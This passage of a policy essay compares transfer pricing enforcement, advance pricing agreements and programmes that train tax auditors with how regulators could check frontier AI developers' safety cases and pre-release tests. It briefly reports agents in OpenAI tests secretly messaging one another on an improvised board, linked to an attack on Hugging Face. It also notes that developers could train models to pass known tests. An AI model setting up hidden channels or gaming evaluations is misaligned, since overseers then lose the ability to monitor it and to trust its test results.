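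South Africa's experience was closer to Chile's. In April 2012, the country moved the burden of proof to companies and gave its tax authority more discretion. Wier (2018), in *Tax-motivated transfer mispricing in South Africa*, compared the prices that importers paid to affiliates and to unrelated suppliers. In 2011, the price paid to an affiliate was 0.72% higher for each percentage point by which the tax rate in the affiliate's country was below South Africa's. The figure fell to 0.45% in 2012 and about 0.3% in the next two years, but rose to 0.85% in 2015.

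Wier suggests that companies expected more audits, saw that none were coming, and went back to their old prices. However, the differences between years are not statistically significant, and the 2013 data cover only about a quarter of imports.

| Study | Reform | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohse and Riedel | Documentation rules in Europe, 1999–2009 | Affiliates' reported profits | Shifting falls by about half |
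| Bustos and colleagues | Reporting, burden of proof and new auditors in Chile, 2011 | Payments to affiliates, prices of goods, tax paid | No detectable effect |
| Wier | Burden of proof and wider discretion in South Africa, 2012 | Prices of imported goods | Possible dip, gone by 2015 |

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Reported profits can change for many reasons, including other measures a government adopts at the same time. Lohse and Riedel checked that two other kinds of anti-avoidance rule did not explain their result, but they had no data on the number or skill of auditors. The Chilean study used data on individual payments, so it is the cleaner test, though it covers only one reform.

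Timing may matter too. Lohse and Riedel observed each affiliate for 4.7 years on average, so a temporary response like the one Wier describes could look permanent in their data. The advisers who moved to Chile had already learned to work with similar rules abroad, while many European companies were facing them for the first time.

Enforcement is probably the most important difference, though none of the three studies tests this directly. South Africa asked for better justifications without adding enough capacity to challenge them. Chile added auditors, but companies added advisers faster. If European authorities were better able to challenge the justifications they received, companies there had more reason to charge prices they could defend.

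### Safety documents as justifications

AI developers write similar documents. A safety framework resembles a master file because it describes the company's general approach. The Model Report that the EU's Code of Practice requires is closer to a local file because it justifies a decision about a particular model. A safety case is also closer to a local file because it presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

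There is less evidence on the quality of these documents than on transfer pricing files. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry, including safety and security practices and testing before release. It also pointed to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, so even a developer that disclosed everything might be relying on weak tests.

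That was in June 2025, before the duties in California and the EU took effect. Developers must now write more, but they still have a lot of discretion over content. To find out how good the documents are, the AI Office could copy the IRS's 2001 study and send teams to compare the documents with the developers' own records. The IRS had to pick 25 companies out of thousands, but the AI Office could visit every frontier developer.

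### Would a safety case change what a developer does?

A written justification can constrain a developer only if some possible event would prove it wrong. A general statement that OpenAI monitored its agents, for example, would have remained true throughout the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But a claim that the agents could not message one another would have been false by 27 June, when staff traced an alert to an improvised message board. If OpenAI had made that claim in a safety case, under a rule that tests stop when such a claim fails, staff could not simply have advised that the run continue.

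An AI regulator should also want the safety case before internal deployment begins, and a new one when the model or its uses change. A tax authority can accept a file written after the price was set, because it can still collect the tax. But a safety case written at release is too late if staff have already been using the model for months.

Penalty protection would be riskier for AI than for tax. A regulator might encourage developers to write safety cases by promising lower fines to those that keep a reasonable one. But if the regulator couldn't tell a reasonable case from a poor one, it would also lower fines for developers whose cases were poor.

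Putting the burden of proof on developers looks more promising, because so much about new models is uncertain. If neither side could show whether a model was dangerous, the developer would have to wait or gather better evidence. This would delay some harmless models, and it would still fail if officials accepted any argument that sounded convincing.

### Could a regulator find the flaw?

The IRS writes that a file prepared in good faith and a few clarifying questions would settle an audit if companies and examiners had the same information. In practice, the file's worst flaw may be something the company left out, such as the legal department's list of licences. A safety case can have the same problem if it leaves out a test that went badly.

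A regulator could require developers to repeat their analysis leaving out one piece of evidence at a time, much as an examiner can drop one comparison company. If the conclusion depended on a single test, even a small agency would then know which test to examine. The regulator could also ask for a list of every relevant test the developer ran, including those it left out of its case. Neither requirement would identify relevant tests that the developer never ran.

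Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, with ways to check developers' safety claims independently. The tax evidence supports the call for verification. Chile's reform gave the tax authority far more information, but companies went on shifting profits much as before.

### Would a compliance industry learn to satisfy the form?

Such an industry is already beginning to form. Law firms publish advice on the AI Office's requests for information, which is legitimate because companies need to know what the law requires. Compliance work in Chile was also useful and left companies with more orderly records, but the services that advisers sold afterward caused problems.

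Frontier developers may rely less on outsiders because they employ many of the people who understand their models best. But their own compliance staff could learn the same kind of lessons as Chile's consultants, such as which claims bring follow-up questions, how to describe an update as immaterial so that no new assessment is due, and which tests a model is likely to pass. Smaller developers could pay people who had worked at larger ones for that knowledge. Because California and New York have nearly the same rules, a document that satisfied one state could be adapted for the other with little work. Common rules make disclosures easier to compare, but they also make it easier for developers to reuse ways of getting around the rules.

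One reason to expect better results in AI is that hiding a flaw doesn't protect the developer from it. A multinational that successfully shifts its profits keeps the money at the government's expense, but a developer that hides a dangerous flaw from its regulator still has a model that may damage its own systems or reputation. The developer therefore has some reason to pay for advice that finds real problems, though competition to release models quickly discourages this.

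Bustos and colleagues suggest regulating the advisers as well as their clients. Governments could require tax advisers to report new tax-saving strategies they sell and increase the penalties for selling illegal ones. An AI regulator could likewise require consultants to report standard methods for keeping a model or an update below a legal threshold. The reports would not cover methods that a developer's own staff invented unless developers had to report too.

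## Advance pricing agreements

A company that writes a transfer pricing file may wait years to learn whether an auditor accepts it. In an advance pricing agreement (APA), the company and one or more tax authorities agree in advance how the company will set certain transfer prices, usually for at least five years. The company tells the authorities a great deal about its business, and the authorities promise not to contest the agreed method as long as the company keeps to the terms.

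### From application to cancellation

The United States has run an APA programme since 1991, and the IRS's *Procedures for Advance Pricing Agreements* (2015) sets out the steps. In its application, the company describes what each affiliate does, what assets it uses and what risks it bears, and proposes a pricing method. It also lists the earlier tax years still open in each country and any corrections auditors have proposed. The company must give the IRS extra time to assess tax for the years the agreement would cover.

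An IRS team then questions the company. If the company has valued a patent in its application, the team might challenge the discount rate, suggest another and ask for a reply. If the agreement is unilateral, the company and the IRS then sign it. If it is bilateral, the IRS must first reach a deal with the other country's tax authority, and the company may have to present its case to both authorities together. The IRS values joint presentations for their efficiency, but they also make it harder for the company to give the two governments different accounts.

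Suppose the group in the royalty example agrees with countries A and B that any royalty from 25 to 35 is acceptable for five years, with a median of 30. If the group charges 35, it pays 18 in tax. Without the agreement, A might insist on a royalty of 25 while B still taxed 35, and the group would pay 20.5. If the group charges 80 despite the agreement, then under the standard American contract, it must correct its taxable profit to what it would have been at the median royalty of 30, and it owes 19.

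Every agreement depends on critical assumptions, facts that have to stay true for the pricing method to remain reliable. The standard assumption is that the company's activities, risks, assets and accounting methods stay materially the same. A change in business results alone is not a material change, though some bilateral agreements add an assumption about profitability.

Each year the company reports, under penalty of perjury, what has changed, whether any assumption has failed, and whether it has found anything false in what it told the IRS earlier. If it later discovers a material error in the report, it has 45 days to correct it.

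Under an advance pricing agreement, the IRS gives up the right to reconsider the agreed pricing method, but it can still check the company's figures and whether the company has kept to the terms. Misey, in *Global View*, slightly overstates this protection with the example of a distributor that agrees to report a cost between $9 and $10 per unit, after which the IRS will not even audit the issue.

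If a critical assumption fails, the IRS cancels the agreement unless the parties revise it. It can also cancel the agreement because of a late report or a mistake about a material fact, and the cancellation usually takes effect from the start of the year concerned. If the company committed fraud, the IRS can revoke the agreement back to its first day and reassess the tax for every year.

### Why companies tell the IRS more than they would in an audit

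In an audit, any document a company hands over might raise its tax bill, so it has little reason to volunteer one. A company applying for an advance pricing agreement (APA) has more reason to disclose, because it needs the tax authority's signature. The IRS can end the talks if it is dissatisfied, and the company has no administrative appeal.

The procedure also makes it safer for a company to be frank with the IRS. The IRS does not treat its review of an application as an examination of the company's books. If the talks fail, neither side can use the other's proposals and arguments as admissions in a dispute over the same years. This protection does not cover facts the company reveals. The file is confidential, although the IRS can share it with treaty partners.

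Timing also helps because, as the IRS points out, the parties discuss the method before either fully knows what it will cost. Unlike a company under audit, one that does not yet know whether its patent will succeed has no result to defend when it chooses a method. But the company still has better forecasts than the IRS and may propose the method that best suits those forecasts.

Companies with the most to hide may never apply. The IRS can insist on extending the agreed method to earlier years, which would be expensive for a group that had been charging 80 instead of 30. The process probably improves disclosure mainly among companies that were already fairly willing to cooperate.

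It is hard to tell how truthful applicants are. According to the annual APA report in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026), the agency signed 2,676 agreements from 1991 to 2025 and cancelled or revoked only 11. The number may be low because companies almost always keep to the terms, or because the IRS seldom finds out when they don't. The IRS can also revise an agreement instead of cancelling it, and the report does not count revisions.

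### A growing queue

Demand for American APAs rose slightly in 2025, but the IRS completed far fewer. The figures for 2024 come from EY's *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 178 |
| Agreements signed | 142 | 110 |
| Applications pending at year end | 560 | 622 |
| Median months to complete | 33.5 | 41.6 |
| Professional staff | 126 | 108 |

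At the 2025 rate, the IRS would need more than five years to clear its queue of applications, even if it received no new ones. New bilateral agreements took 50 months on average. Half of the agreements signed were renewals, which tend to go faster.

The office lost staff in a wider round of cuts at the IRS, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. Staff fell by 14% and signed agreements by 23%, so the office signed about a tenth fewer agreements per person. EY suggests that tariffs and economic uncertainty made other governments tougher negotiators, and notes that 2023 and 2024 had been unusually productive.

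Much of the term a company pays for passes before the agreement is signed. A company that asks for a five-year agreement and waits 41.6 months has about a year and a half left when it signs. The IRS often extends the term for this reason, and the average agreement signed in 2025 covered six years.

Most agreements also avoid the hardest valuation. For 86% of the 2025 transactions in goods and intangibles, the parties picked one company in the group, generally the simplest, and compared its profit with that of independent companies. If the company in A only distributed the product, they might agree that it should keep a margin of 4% and pay the rest to the patent's owner, without having to value the patent. This is practical, but it works only if the company they picked really is simple.

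### Who can afford an agreement

A new application costs $121,600, a renewal $65,900 and a small case $57,500, according to the IRS's *Update to APA user fees*. Advisers' fees are probably larger, since advisers have to prepare the application and then answer questions for three or four years. The IRS's estimate that a request takes 60 hours to prepare looks low.

The application fee is about 1% of one year's disputed tax for a group that disagrees with a tax authority over $12.5 million in tax a year. For a company with $50,000 a year in dispute, even the fee for a small case is more than a year's disputed tax, so the company will usually do better to document its pricing adequately and accept the risk that the authority will challenge it.

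The tax authority also needs enough skilled staff to run the process. The American office had 30 economists and 63 team leaders at the end of 2025 and was still falling behind. A small authority would have to take its best auditors off live cases to negotiate with companies that volunteered, which may not be the ones it most needs to examine.

### Coca-Cola's 1996 agreement

Coca-Cola and the IRS are in court over a pricing method they negotiated in a closing agreement, not an APA. The 1996 agreement settled the company's tax for 1987 to 1995 and set a profit formula for the foreign affiliates that make the concentrate for its drinks. Bloomberg Tax's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?* explains that the affiliates first received a 10% margin on sales to independent bottlers, then split the remaining profit equally with the American parent. On sales of 100 with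 a profit of 60, an affiliate would keep 10 plus half of the remaining 50, or 35, and the parent would get 25.

Coca-Cola kept using the formula after 1995, and IRS auditors let it stand for a decade. The IRS then abandoned it for seven affiliates and calculated their profits from those of independent bottlers. This moved about $9 billion of income from 2007 to 2009 to the American parent, and the US Tax Court upheld the change in 2020. Coca-Cola's *U.S. Tax Court Enters Decision in Ongoing Dispute* put the bill at about $2.7 billion, or $6.0 billion with interest. The company has paid, but it used the same formula in later years. The case could cost it as much as $20 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coca-Cola, IRS Battle Over Billions* (2026).

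The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 25 June 2026. Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up* summarises the arguments. Coca-Cola accepts that the IRS could change methods but says it had to give notice first. The company had organised its business around a formula that the IRS had repeatedly accepted in audits, and the IRS still applies that formula to 11 of Coca-Cola's 18 foreign concentrate affiliates. The government replies that each tax year stands alone. The 1996 agreement protected Coca-Cola from certain penalties if it kept using the formula, but did not guarantee that the resulting tax would be correct. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

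An APA would have named the future years it covered and bound the IRS to the formula for those years. It would also have expired, so every few years Coca-Cola would have had to reapply and describe its current business, and the IRS would have had to decide whether the formula still made sense. The actual arrangement gave neither side this protection. Coca-Cola relied on the IRS's silence, and the IRS left a formula from 1996 in place for years before concluding that it sent far too much profit abroad.

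Coca-Cola's lawyers may instead have known exactly what the agreement covered and taken a risk that succeeded for a long time. Either way, a negotiated method can stay in use well after the agreed period ends, simply because changing it is awkward.

### LuxLeaks and the state-aid cases

In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of confidential Luxembourg tax rulings, a leak known as LuxLeaks. A tax ruling is a government's advance confirmation of how it will tax an arrangement, and some rulings work as unilateral APAs. The accounting firm PwC had obtained the leaked rulings for more than 300 companies, and one Luxembourg official, Marius Kohl, had approved many of them.

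LuxLeaks showed two dangers of private deals between companies and tax authorities. One is capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. Officials who negotiate with the same few advisers year after year may start to see a signed agreement as a success in itself. The other is secrecy, which prevented rivals from asking for the same terms and governments that were losing tax from objecting to the rulings.

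The European Commission was already investigating such rulings under the EU's state-aid law, which forbids governments to favour particular companies. It argued that a ruling which accepts too low a profit is a subsidy, and ordered governments to recover the unpaid tax. It lost most of the best-known cases:

| Company | Country | Tax to recover | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | Netherlands | €20–30 million | Commission lost, 2019 |
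| Fiat | Luxembourg | €20–30 million | Commission lost, 2022 |
| Engie | Luxembourg | About €120 million | Commission lost, 2023 |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | About €250 million | Commission lost, 2023 |
| Apple | Ireland | Up to €13 billion | Commission won, 2024 |

Apple's case was by far the largest. Irish rulings from 1991 and 2007 had let two Apple companies assign most of their profit to head offices outside Ireland that, according to the Commission, existed only on paper. A lower EU court sided with Apple in 2020, but the Court of Justice overruled it in 2024.

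The Commission's defeats do not prove that the other rulings were accurate. In the Fiat case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission should have judged the ruling by Luxembourg's tax law, not by the Commission's own version of the arm's-length principle. In the Starbucks case, a lower court found that pointing out faults in a pricing method was not enough to show that the company had paid too little tax. The Commission needed a better figure for what the company should have paid. Such a figure is usually hard to find, because an outside authority that reviews a deal years later has less information than the officials who signed it, and they had less than the company.

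Defenders of APAs can fairly reply that these rulings lacked the most important safeguard, the participation of the other country. Luxembourg was in the position of country B in the royalty example, so it had little reason to ask whether the profit it taxed belonged there. In a bilateral agreement, country A also negotiates, and it loses tax revenue if the royalty is too high. Of the 110 American agreements signed in 2025, 90 were bilateral and six involved more than two countries. Two governments that negotiate many cases together could still trade concessions between cases, but neither can give away the other's tax without its consent.

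APAs have also become less secret. Since 2017, EU governments have had to automatically exchange information about new cross-border rulings and APAs. The IRS keeps individual agreements confidential but publishes its procedure, a model contract and yearly statistics. A company can therefore learn the rules without seeing what its competitors agreed to.

### Testing AI models by agreement

AI developers also negotiate access with governments before a release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary access as well, and the two institutes tested some models together later in 2024.

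These agreements resemble the first half of an APA. The developer gives officials access to its model before making an important decision, and may get useful expert advice. But the institutes cannot promise to leave the model alone afterwards, because they have no power to approve or block it. A developer that dislikes their findings can release the model anyway.

In June 2026 President Trump issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which orders officials to design a fuller arrangement. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order describes all this as voluntary and rules out using it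 to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. It held the general release until the administration approved it in July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

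Conner (2026), in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner's earlier, longer piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no developer can treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center leans left and is hostile to the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary licensing system.

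The framework was reportedly finished in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. But the IRS publishes the rules for its confidential pricing agreements, whereas the administration has withheld the AI framework's rules too. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a reasonable compromise in which the tests stay classified but developers can tell from a public threshold whether they face a review.

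Unpublished rules also give officials enough discretion to be too harsh on a company they dislike. This danger was not prominent in the Luxembourg cases, where officials may have been too lenient. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The export controls may still have been justified on security grounds, as Conner accepts, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

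### What would a developer get in return?

A multinational applies for an APA because it wants certainty. AI developers probably want certainty too, since an unexpected delay can make them lose a lead over their competitors. When OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6, its chief executive called this bad news and promised general access as fast as possible.

The American framework currently offers companies little certainty. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what developers gain by offering access. A company in this position has a reason to hand over whatever the government asks for, but not to volunteer a worrying test result, because it has no promise that candour will count in its favour.

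An AI regulator should not, however, offer as much certainty as a tax authority does. If the IRS agrees to a royalty that is too high, the government loses money for about six years. The IRS can also agree not to revise the price of an intangible once the real earnings are known. A regulator that made the same promise about an AI model might be unable to intervene if the model caused serious harm.

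The regulator could safely make more limited promises, such as to publish the kinds of abilities it will test, decide within a fixed time, and explain any refusal to the developer. It would keep the right to reopen the case if new evidence appeared. It could also copy the IRS's distinction between facts and proposals. A developer could then suggest a safeguard during talks without the regulator later treating the suggestion as an admission that the model was unsafe, but the developer would still have to answer for any false test result it reported.

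### Could the assumptions be written down?

Many of the assumptions behind an AI safety test are easy to state. A regulator might accept a model on condition that the developer does not retrain it, connect it to new tools, remove its safeguards or let it run unsupervised for more than an hour. These conditions resemble those in an APA, and the developer could report any change.

Writing down what the model can do is much harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* calls the definition of a covered frontier model both the most consequential part of the order and the hardest to carry out. A test shows what testers managed to get a model to do, and users may later find a better way to draw out the same ability even though nothing about the model itself has changed.

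An agreement for AI would therefore need to reverse the tax rule on changed results. Under the standard APA, a company whose profits double keeps its agreement, provided its business is the same. If an AI model turned out to be twice as good at hacking as the tests had indicated, the regulator should want the agreement to lapse even if the developer had changed nothing.

The IRS has a more useful definition, which treats a fact as material if knowing it could reasonably have led to an agreement with significantly different terms. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer judges whether a change has undermined its own safety case. A test based on what the regulator would have done is stricter, though the developer would still apply it first.

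The rules on signatures would also work well for AI. A corporate officer who signs an APA must have personal knowledge of its subject and duties beyond obtaining such agreements. An AI regulator could likewise require a signature from someone who runs the research, rather than from a compliance officer who has only read the summary. This would encourage at least one senior person to ask what the company had left out, though it would not make a weak test stronger.

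### How long would an agreed method last?

APAs are worth the trouble because companies repeat the same transactions year after year. A distributor that sells machinery in 2026 will probably still sell it in 2031. If an AI developer had applied for a similar agreement in mid-June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and waited the median time, it would have received the agreement in early December 2026. The agreement would have described a model several generations old. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and was offering GPT-6 Astra by October.

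An AI regulator could work much faster than the IRS because it would have a handful of applicants instead of 622 and would not need another government's approval. The median wait for an APA is about 42 times as long as the 30 days in the American order. But a short deadline makes officials depend more on tests the developer has already run, especially if the regulator has few experts. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the current administration had done no preparatory hiring and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. Khan served the other party, but his complaint about staffing is a practical one.

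The procedure would be the more durable part of an agreement. A developer could commit for several years to notify the regulator when it starts using a new model internally, give testers access by a set date, and keep the records testers need. Officials would change the tests for each model. The agreement should still have an expiry date. Coca-Cola's pricing formula stayed in use for years without one, and outdated safety tests could too if both sides found them convenient.

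### Would a second authority check the first?

In a bilateral advance pricing agreement, the second tax authority is a strong check because the two governments are competing for the same tax revenue. Two AI institutes have no such conflict. If the American institute is too lenient about a model, the British one does not lose a sum it can calculate and demand back.

A second institute might still find problems that the first one missed. If each had a 30% chance of recognising a hidden problem and they worked independently, at least one would recognise it 51% of the time. The gain would be much smaller if both used the same tests or relied on the same records from the developer. Governments that want this benefit should therefore let each institute design its own tests, even though a shared set would be cheaper and make the results easier to compare.

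Governments whose countries use a model heavily but earn little from it may have the strongest reason to challenge a lenient decision. They most resemble country A, since they bear some of the risk while the developer's home country collects most of the profit. To do so, they would need access to the model or the test results. According to Conner, one question the unpublished American framework leaves open is whether a developer that joins it may still share its models with foreign governments.

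## Programmes that build regulators' skills

A government that obtains a model's test results still needs people who can interpret them. Tax authorities in poorer countries face the same problem with transfer pricing files. The earlier deterrence example showed that examining companies deters little if the examiners can't recognise a problem. Tax Inspectors Without Borders (TIWB), launched in 2015 by the OECD and the UN Development Programme, tries to teach tax auditors that skill. It places experienced auditors in developing countries' tax administrations, where they work on live cases with local staff.

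### How a programme works

According to Tax Inspectors Without Borders' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a tax authority that wants help must fill in a request form, and the programme's secretariat then looks for a suitable expert. The expert may be a serving official on loan from another tax administration or someone from a roster of current and former officials. OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders Annual Report* (2026) counts 32 lending administrations and 189 people on the roster. Donors cover the cost.

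The host and the expert first agree on terms of reference. The host generally makes the expert a "special advisor" and in most cases gives them access to confidential taxpayer files. Tax Inspectors Without Borders' *Expert Starter Kit* explains that the expert may have to swear the same oath of secrecy as local officials, and that the duty of secrecy never expires. Experts who return to their own tax administration can't tell it what they learned, even if the same corporate group operates there.

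Some countries' laws restrict foreign experts from taking part in tax audits. British officials began advising Pakistan's tax authority in 2014, but only on cases with the taxpayer's name removed. In 2018 Pakistan added foreign experts to the list of people who may take part in an audit, and a full programme began that year, according to OECD/UNDP's *Annual Report 2018/19* (2019).

A programme usually lasts 18 to 24 months and includes six to eight visits, with remote help in between. The expert advises, while the host sets the scope of the work and remains responsible for its audits. TIWB does not send experts to do audits without local staff.

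In the royalty example, country A's auditors might have the company's file but not know what is missing from it. An expert who had seen many such files could tell them to ask for the forecasts the group used when it moved the patent. The expert might also tell them to demand the forecasts from the whole group, because the local subsidiary may not have them. Auditors in Costa Rica learned to do this through TIWB.

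These programmes can be small. In Lesotho's second programme, which began in November 2024, one expert visited once in 2025, worked remotely for the rest of the year and helped with six audits. Some of those audits are far enough along for the authority to send a tax bill. The expert also recommended that Lesotho write dedicated transfer pricing regulations.

### What the totals count

By the end of 2025 TIWB had started 165 programmes in 71 countries and territories, and 51 were still running.

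| Region | Tax assessed | Tax collected | Collected as a share of assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $5.45 billion | $2.20 billion | 40% |
| Asia and the Pacific | $1.00 billion | $318 million | 32% |
| Eastern Europe | $334 million | $79 million | 24% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $880 million | $122 million | 14% |
| Total | $7.67 billion | $2.72 billion | 35% |

An assessment is a tax authority's claim that a company owes more tax. The company can appeal, a court can reduce or cancel the bill, and a company that loses may still take years to pay. According to the OECD/UNDP report for 2018/19, some host countries have no earlier rulings on transfer pricing, and some judges may be unable to review such complex cases. Companies will probably pay part of the $5 billion gap later, and they may never have owed some of the rest.

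The newest figures fit this. A year earlier, the totals were $6.39 billion assessed and $2.4 billion collected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders to Fuel Industry-Specific Audits* (2025). Assessments have since grown by about $1.3 billion, and collections by only $0.3 billion.

TIWB also reports that tax authorities disallowed $2.53 billion in losses that companies had hoped to set against future profits. This is worth much less than the similar amount collected in tax, because at a tax rate of 25% it would bring in at most about $630 million, and only if the companies later made enough profit.

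The African results include joint work with the African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), an association of African tax authorities. ATAF (2026) reports that the audits it supported in 2025 led to assessments of $907.8 million. Governments collected $685.8 million of this, or 76%, which is more than double TIWB's share.

The kind of tax probably explains much of the difference. *ATAF Records $907.8m in Tax Assessments in 2025* (Christopher) attributes $47.1 million of the gains to transfer pricing audits, $143 million to value-added tax on cross-border sales and $3.6 million to digital services taxes. Most of the remaining money has no published breakdown, but *African Tax Forum Helped Raise $686M In 2025, Report Says* (Pinner, 2026) reports that collections rose by more than 350% in a year, largely through action on value-added tax.

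To collect value-added tax, an official has to find out what a company sold and for how much, which is much easier than working out what unrelated companies would have charged for a unique patent. Only 7% of what ATAF's members collected definitely came from transfer pricing, so ATAF's total is weak evidence that training helps officials with the kind of judgement an AI regulator has to make.

### Would the money have come in anyway?

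The OECD and UNDP calculate that Tax Inspectors Without Borders (TIWB) raises $125 for every dollar invested. According to TIWB's own website, Kenya raised over $1,000 for every dollar spent on tackling tax avoidance, and *Does the World Need Tax Inspectors Without Borders?* (Goulder, 2019) gives the same return for Senegal. The IRS, by comparison, expects about $4 for each extra dollar it spends on enforcement.

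High returns are plausible in a country that has hardly ever audited a multinational, since the first auditors to look will find the easiest cases. But these ratios count all the tax from a case, including any that the authority would have collected without the programme. Suppose a tax authority collects $10 million from multinationals one year and $30 million the next, with an expert's help. If it also expanded its transfer pricing team, as Georgia did from four people to ten, it might have collected some of the extra $20 million without the expert. Governments are also likely to ask for help when they have already decided to get tougher on multinationals.

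A comparison group would help measure TIWB's effect. TIWB has had more demand than it can meet, so it could draw lots to decide which qualified applicants start first, then compare them with those still waiting. Tax revenue would be a noisy measure, because one big case can dominate a small country's results. The number of audits completed, and how many are upheld on appeal, might be better measures.

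Even a proven increase in revenue would not show that local auditors had learned anything, because the expert might have done the difficult thinking. The better test is what the auditors do after the expert leaves. Outsiders can't easily check this, because TIWB publishes revenue figures only by region to keep governments and taxpayers anonymous, as Goulder notes.

*TIWB Stocktake Results* (2020) is an internal review of Tax Inspectors Without Borders (TIWB), led by one of its advisers, but it is fairly frank. It judged that TIWB had only "partially achieved" its goal of building audit capacity, and found that most of the effort had gone into reaching a target of 100 programmes. It recommended a stronger system for measuring whether auditors had learned from the work.

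TIWB has since reported that in Seychelles, 12 auditors completed 20 cases and issued the country's first transfer pricing assessment. Egypt is the most convincing example. It had never done a transfer pricing audit before its first programme, during which it opened 25 and finished eight in 16 months. In 2025 it joined the administrations that lend experts to others. But TIWB picked these successes itself, so we can't tell from them how typical Egypt is.

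The closest independent evidence is about a similar programme, in which Norwegian tax officials help their counterparts in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Zanzibar. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Tax Administration's Capacity Building Program* (Fugelsnes, Engen and Tomaškovičová, 2025), a review for Norway's aid agency, found that the host administrations valued the help, and found anecdotal evidence that they had improved. But the programme's reporting was so poor that after seven years and 100 million kroner it was "not clear what has been achieved". The programme had also spread the work among more than 100 officials, each only slightly involved, so it had to keep introducing new people to the projects.

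Nobody has yet shown how much of the reported revenue comes from sending experts, but I would not conclude that sending them fails. People who receive the help generally like it, and working through a real case with a good auditor very likely teaches them something.

### The expert's other loyalties

Suppose the expert helping country A works for the tax authority of country B, where the group's patent is. If A cuts the royalty from 80 to 30, B may have to refund tax, so the expert would be helping A at the expense of their own employer. Tax Inspectors Without Borders' *Managing (potential) Conflict of Interest* covers this problem. Country A can move the expert to another audit, restrict what they work on, or ask for someone else. It can also ask whether the company objects, but that seems a poor safeguard here because the company would benefit from an auditor with a reason to leave the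 royalty alone.

Experts sign a declaration that they have no conflict of interest and must report any that arise later. The guidance is right that they are best placed to spot one, because they know their own past work and interests, but the host then has to rely on disclosure from the person with the conflict. The main concern in the 2020 review was that industry specialists might not mention that they used to work for the company under audit.

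### Losing trained staff

Training auditors also makes them more valuable to the companies' advisers, who hired from Chile's tax authority after its reform. The OECD/UNDP report for 2018/19 says host administrations lose staff mainly to private firms, mainly because of pay. Some also waste their training by rotating specialists into other departments. If a team of ten trained auditors loses a fifth of its members each year and doesn't replace them, about five are left after three years.

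Uganda's tax authority could not afford raises, so its TIWB expert proposed a team with several grades, which would give auditors promotions to work towards and spread the cost over several years. Written tools also help, because the agency keeps them when staff leave. Ghana's auditors now use a standard information request that they prepared with TIWB experts, and Georgia has its own manual and two training courses.

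Rich countries can also lose skill, as the IRS's advance pricing office did in the staff cuts of 2025. Hiring replacements would not immediately restore it, because a new examiner has to learn about a company from its file, while the company may still employ the people who wrote that file.

### How many people AI regulators have

Published staff figures for the EU's AI Office seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports the Commission's count of more than 140 staff in the whole office, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36, and Soares put the safety team at 38. These smaller figures are probably counts of the same unit, taken at slightly different times or with different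 rules about whom to include.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff between them, and that about 40 more posts are expected across both in 2027. The total would reach about 111 if the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200 people. They now have just over two for each of the 30-odd companies that received requests for information in August.

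The AI Office has had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in 2025, found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faced pressure to balance nationalities. The Commission has since filled at least one important vacancy by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

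Britain's AISI had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. It has recruited senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at least two from the AI Office. This suggests governments can attract experts if they change their hiring rules.

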